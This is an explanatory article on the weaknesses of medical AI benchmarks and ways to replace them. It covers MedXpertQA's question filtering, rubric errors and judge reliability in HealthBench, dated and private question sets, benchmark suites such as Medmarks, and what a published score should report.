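A Mass General Brigham study published in April 2026 tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardised cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models received each case in stages, as a doctor would learn about a patient, and medical students scored each stage against a reference manual. The models often did badly at the diagnostic stages. MedQA can't show this weakness because its questions give all the findings at once and include the right diagnosis or treatment among the options.

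## Repairing or replacing a worn-out benchmark

Correcting MedQA's answer key would make its scores more accurate but would do little to separate the best models. o1-preview may already match about 99% of the answers that Google's physicians didn't unanimously reject, which would leave newer models only about one point to gain. Builders who want to compare leading models therefore need different questions, a different format or both. Each of these options usually brings back a familiar weakness.

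| Option | What it gains | Weakness it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Harder exam questions | Room for strong models to improve | Wrong keys build up among the questions that everyone fails |
| Free-text answers marked by rubric | Tests what a model would write to a patient or doctor | Errors in the criteria, and scores that depend on the judge |
| New, dated questions | Less time for questions to leak | Difficulty changes between releases, and each release ages |
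| Private questions | Developers can't collect them from the web | Outsiders can't check the key |
| A suite of many benchmarks | No single test decides the result | The suite inherits the flaws of its members |

### Harder examination questions

MedXpertQA keeps the multiple-choice format but raises the difficulty. Its text part began as 26,675 questions from licensing examinations, specialty board examinations and textbooks, and ended as a test of 2,450. *MedXpertQA* describes five steps:

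1. The builders used records of how candidates had answered to drop questions that people found easy.
2. Eight models then made 14 attempts at each question between them. If any of the weaker models was right in all four of its attempts, the builders dropped the question. This left 2,612.
3. They removed 34 near-duplicates, using edit distance and an embedding model.
4. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the questions and wrote new wrong options to bring each question up to ten. The builders had first deleted wrong options that few candidates chose.
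5. Licensed doctors reviewed the result. They corrected most of the faults they found and deleted 123 questions.

The first step measured difficulty with the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here N is the number of options, ŷᵢ is the share of candidates who chose option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. Suppose 40% of candidates choose the recorded answer to a four-option question. If the rest divide evenly among the wrong options, B is 0.12. If 50% choose the same wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two, B is 0.15. The measure therefore favors questions with one tempting wrong answer, while plain accuracy is 40% in both cases.

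It favors wrong keys even more. If 90% of candidates choose the correct option but the key names an option that only 5% chose, B is about 0.43. The model filter has the same bias. Suppose 2% of the original keys were wrong, or about 530, and half of those questions survived both filters. Those questions would make up about 10% of the 2,612 that remained, and the expert reviewers would have to catch them.

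These were the main scores on the text part at launch:

| Model or group | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.67% | 10% sample |
| Candidates preparing for examinations | 42.60% | Recorded answers to the original versions |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.76% | All |
| o3-mini | 37.30% | 10% sample |
| GPT-4o | 30.37% | All |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.31% | All |

The team couldn't afford to run o1 on the whole test. o1 got 109 of 244 questions right, or 44.67%, and the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 51%, which includes the human score of 42.6%. The human score is a poor baseline. The candidates answered the original questions, which mostly had fewer options, and the builders had kept many of those questions because candidates got them wrong. The score therefore depends on how strict the filter was as well as how much the candidates knew.

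Later studies also found the test hard. Warner and colleagues report a mean score of about 24% across the models in *Medmarks*. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the best of 19 open models with up to about 8 billion parameters scored 23.0%. But the newest models in *Medmarks* are from the generation of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to how much the best current models could still improve on the test.

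The rewording was meant to reduce the effect of leaked questions, but the evidence that it did so is weak. The builders compared GPT-4o's reasoning with the published explanations before and after the change. The overlap was already low, and fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 out of a maximum of 1. A model that learned an answer from the original question can also still use it on the reworded one.

### The cost of choosing questions that models fail

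Removing the questions that particular models answer correctly puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. If a builder drops every question that A got right, 400 remain. A now scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, although both scored 60% on the full set.

MedXpertQA's rule is milder because it removed a question only if a weak model answered it correctly four times in a row. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly would do that only 41% of the time, so many questions it usually gets right would stay in the test. The model used for filtering is still at a smaller disadvantage, which may extend to newer models from the same developer if they make similar mistakes.

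Builders can limit the problem by naming the models used to filter the questions and leaving those models out of the ranking. They can also keep a random sample of the unfiltered questions. If model B beats model A on the filtered test but not on the sample, the filter may have produced B's lead.

### Free-text answers marked by rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply in each one. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and a model judge (GPT-4.1 in the official setup) decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

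*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rule, in which each criterion is worth a number of points, negative if it describes an error or a danger. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the highest possible total. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with anything below 0 raised to 0.

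Suppose the woman with palpitations had described her symptoms to a chatbot from home. An invented rubric might mark two replies like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks about chest pain, fainting and breathlessness | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to bear down to slow her heart while she waits | +3 | Met | Not met |
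| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests taking a relative's heart medicine | −8 | Not met | Met |

Reply A earns 15 of the 20 possible points and scores 0.75. Reply B earns 17 but loses 8 for the dangerous suggestion, so it scores 0.45. A multiple-choice question about adenosine would not show these differences.

HealthBench Professional applies the same idea to 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Its rubrics are much shorter, with an average of 2.16 criteria per conversation, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Rubrics Fail*).

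Scores on HealthBench still leave room for improvement. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.61 on the 500 conversations that Farrow and colleagues sampled. Hisada and colleagues tested newer models on 79 conversations they had machine-translated into Japanese. The top four were Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.56), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.54), the Japanese medical model Weblab-MedLLM (0.52) and GPT-6.1-Sol (0.50). Those models aren't necessarily worse than o3, because the language, the judge and the choice of conversations all differed.

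### Wrong and contradictory criteria

A rubric is a kind of answer key, so it can contain key errors. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines and similar documents. They used a model to look for supporting passages and then checked its work by hand. After they set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, 985 remained:

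| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 (89%) |
| The document has nothing on the point | 67 |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The document states that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |

They lower the 89% to 86% to allow for mistakes in their own check. The 28 criteria that a guideline contradicts (2.8%) are the most likely to be wrong, although some may be right and the guideline out of date. Each conversation has about two criteria, so one wrong criterion can determine much of the score.

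Kaul and Khurshid instead see the 86% as a sign that the doctors who wrote the criteria may have relied on guidelines more than they do in practice. In large studies, doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Relying more on guidelines would make the criteria easier to defend, but less useful for judging care that guidelines don't cover well.

Doctors who adapted HealthBench for Japan found more obvious faults. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, not from translation or differences between countries. Some rubric sentences broke off partway through, and one criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid advice that the reply should have given.

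One rubric awarded 7 points for telling a patient to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice. Suppose the rubric's other positive criteria add up to 20 points, so that scores are calculated out of 27. A reply that recommends stopping can then score at most 17/27 (63%), and one that doesn't can score at most 20/27 (74%). Contradictory criteria therefore lower the highest score a reply can get, as a wrong answer key does in a multiple-choice test.

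Other criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. In a chest pain conversation translated from Brazilian Portuguese into Japanese, the rubric still gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. The 18 models answered the Japanese version three times each, and none of the 54 replies earned those points. When the criterion used Japan's number (119) instead, 48 of the same replies earned them. The score for one Claude Opus 5.5 reply rose from 0.51 to 0.84 when four of its 25 verdicts changed.

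But the 18 models ranked in much the same order on both versions of the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A stable ranking is weak evidence that a rubric is correct, because a criterion that every model fails lowers all their scores without changing their order.

### How much depends on the judge

Changing the judge can move a score more than changing the model. Ren and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 HealthBench questions and gave the same answers to two judges. GPT-4.1 scored them at 0.247 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini at 0.420, so scores from different judges aren't comparable. Because they tested only one model, the result doesn't show whether a new judge would also change how models rank.

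Warner and colleagues included HealthBench in *Medmarks* but replaced its official judge, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. They also noticed that some new judges have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. That may make the marking fairer, but the score then depends on the judge's own assessment as well as the published key.

Even a single judge isn't fully consistent. When Hisada and colleagues had their main judge mark the same replies twice using the same criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts differed.

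OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid object that agreement isn't accuracy. They looked at 5,105 HealthBench replies that GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each checked for factual errors:

| Clinicians' verdict | GPT-4.1 found the reply accurate | GPT-4.1 found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Both found it accurate | 3,175 | 221 |
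| They disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both found an error | 246 | 205 |

The two clinicians disagreed on a quarter of the replies, so the judge often has no settled answer to match. More worryingly, the bottom row shows that when both clinicians found a factual error, GPT-4.1 missed it 55% of the time. Its overall agreement looks good mainly because most replies were accurate.

A judge can do better than this, at least when it is compared with verdicts that physicians have settled together. In the Japanese study, physicians settled 997 verdicts through discussion, and all nine judge configurations matched these more closely than one physician's first verdicts matched another's. Anyone who uses a judge should run a similar check on their own questions and report separately how often the judge misses errors.

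### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can penalise only the mistakes its authors thought of. In the invented rubric for the woman with palpitations, a reply that told her to take a hundred times the safe dose of her medicine would lose no points, because no criterion mentions doses.

Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They took replies from o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. They then scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their assessments, they judged that the error would have changed the diagnosis or treatment.

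The most common result was a tie. If we count a tie as half a win, the original reply beat the altered one about 60% of the time on HealthBench and only slightly more than 50% on HealthBench Professional, where random choice would give 50% on either. Rubrics caught bad treatments and failures to send patients for urgent care fairly often, but usually missed wrong doses and numerical thresholds, errors the reviewers had considered serious.

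Searching for evidence can catch some of these errors. For 380 pairs with tied scores, the team broke each reply into claims and checked them against web results. The search flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the unaltered replies, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong. For now, such a check is better for choosing which replies a clinician should read than for adjusting a score.

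### New questions and the documents behind them

Another way to replace a benchmark is to keep writing new questions from recent documents. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) is based on 162 drug labels, trial records and clinical guidelines dated from January 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and experts reviewed them. The team designed the process to be repeated with newer documents.

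The benchmark has 2,280 questions with answers, but only 922 are distinct. The other 1,358 are copies with changes such as typing errors or a different patient age. These are useful for testing consistency, but they add little to the range of medicine the test covers.

The documents' dates also protect less against contamination than they seem to. Bhattarai and colleagues give December 2023 as the training cutoff of the models they tested. But OpenAI released one of those models, o1, in December 2024, after most of the period the documents cover, so newer data added late in its training could have included some of them. Later models could have been trained on all of them.

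Leaks matter less on this benchmark than on MedQA, because the model receives the relevant text with each question. Like PubMedQA, it therefore tests reading rather than medical knowledge. o1 scored 0.92 on drug labels, on a scale where 1 means its answers fully overlapped with the key. All four models did much worse on trial records, partly because they often replied "Not Available" when the answer was in the text.

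Taking answers from official documents creates another kind of answer-key error. Kaul and Khurshid describe a woman whose doctors cured her repeated inflammation of the pancreas with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The drug's label doesn't list this use. When Kaul and Khurshid gave Gemini the label and asked it to verify the answer "ineffective", Gemini wrongly confirmed that answer. A label records what a regulator has approved, so a question based on one should be about what the label states, not whether the drug works.

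Hospital records avoid that problem. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from 1,000 hospital admissions. Models have to identify a medicine missing from the patient's prescriptions or choose the procedures that the patient had. GPT-5 did best, with 64.1%. The multiple-choice format needs no judge, but the answer key records what the doctors did, so a model could lose marks for picking a different drug that would have worked just as well.

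New releases also differ in difficulty, as the Spanish specialist examinations showed. A builder can correct for this by running a few older models on every release. If those models all drop by about 5 points, the new questions are probably harder, and the builder should add about 5 points to a newer model's score before comparing it with scores on the previous release.

### Keeping the questions private

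Private questions can't leak onto a study website, but secrecy makes the answer key harder to check. Outsiders found the errors in MedQA, MMLU and MedCalc-Bench because they could read the questions and answers. If those tests had been private, the errors might still be there, and a company could have dismissed a low score without anyone knowing whether the key was wrong.

Keeping test data private makes results harder to check. Warner and colleagues object that MedHELM, a Stanford suite with more than 30 datasets, relies largely on restricted data, so other researchers can't reproduce its results. Hospitals often have good reasons to restrict patient records, but readers then have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions also don't stay fully secret, because testing a closed model through its developer's service means sending them to that developer.

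As a compromise between a public and a secret test, a builder can publish a random fifth of the questions with their answers and keep the rest private. If clinicians outside the team find 6 wrong keys among 200 published questions, the error rate in the whole test is probably between 1% and 6%. The builder can also let independent clinicians audit the private part under a confidentiality agreement, then publish each set when a new one replaces it. This would cost more than a public test, but it would protect the private questions while they are in use and still let outsiders check the answer key.

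### Suites of many benchmarks

*Medmarks* takes the opposite approach and makes everything public. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models in 71 configurations on a suite of 30 benchmarks. A program can check the answers to 19 of these, which include multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, and models grade the open-ended ones. The suite combines each model's results into a win rate, which measures how well it does against the others.

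The benefit of a wide suite is clearest when its two halves rank models differently, which a single examination benchmark could not show. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the automatically marked benchmarks, with a win rate of 0.66, but eighth of the twelve models listed for the open-ended ones, with 0.47. GPT-5.2 came fifth on the automatically marked benchmarks and first on the open-ended ones.

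The judges may have influenced the second result. GPT-5 mini graded nearly all the open-ended answers, and OpenAI models took three of the top four places. For most benchmarks, the team added a second judge from another company, which should reduce any bias toward models from a judge's own company. That second judge was often a Gemini model, yet Gemini 3 Pro still did poorly, so such bias can't be the whole explanation.

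Combining benchmarks doesn't remove their flaws. The suite keeps the original answer keys despite the errors its own physician found, and several of its tests draw on similar exam questions, so the same leak could raise more than one score. A win rate also depends on the other models in the comparison. Adding ten weak models would raise a strong model's win rate even if its answers stayed the same.

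### What builders leave undocumented

Most builders don't report the checks that would reveal these problems. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria covering benchmarks from design to maintenance. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) published a version at the ACL conference with the same number of benchmarks and criteria.

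| Weakness | Benchmarks, of 56 |
|---|---|
| Contamination not addressed | 49 (88%) |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 (66%) |
| No clear audit or expert review of the data | 31 (55%) |
| Safety and fairness not part of the design | 25 (45%) |
| Only one aspect measured, such as accuracy | 19 (34%) |

A language model gave the first scores, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. The review relied on public papers, code and websites, so the 88% counts benchmarks whose builders didn't adequately explain in public how they dealt with contamination. It doesn't mean that 88% are contaminated, and some builders may have done checks that they never described. But a reader can't rely on an unpublished check, and adding a marker text or dating the questions takes very little work.

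### What a published score should state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a score on a medical benchmark:

- the version of the benchmark, the split, the number of questions and the number of options
- the exact model, prompt, reasoning setting and number of attempts, and any search tool it used
- the number of right answers, a confidence interval and the score expected from guessing
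- the version of the answer key, and the score with and without questions that reviewers have flagged
- the dates of the questions, the model's training cutoff and the results of any contamination check, including the rule for a match
- whether the developer trained the model on the benchmark's training split, and whether the builders used the model to choose or write questions
- for free-text answers, the judge's name and version, its prompt and how often it missed errors that clinicians found
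- who provided any human score, and whether they answered the same questions in the same format
- where to find the model's answer to each question, unless the test is private
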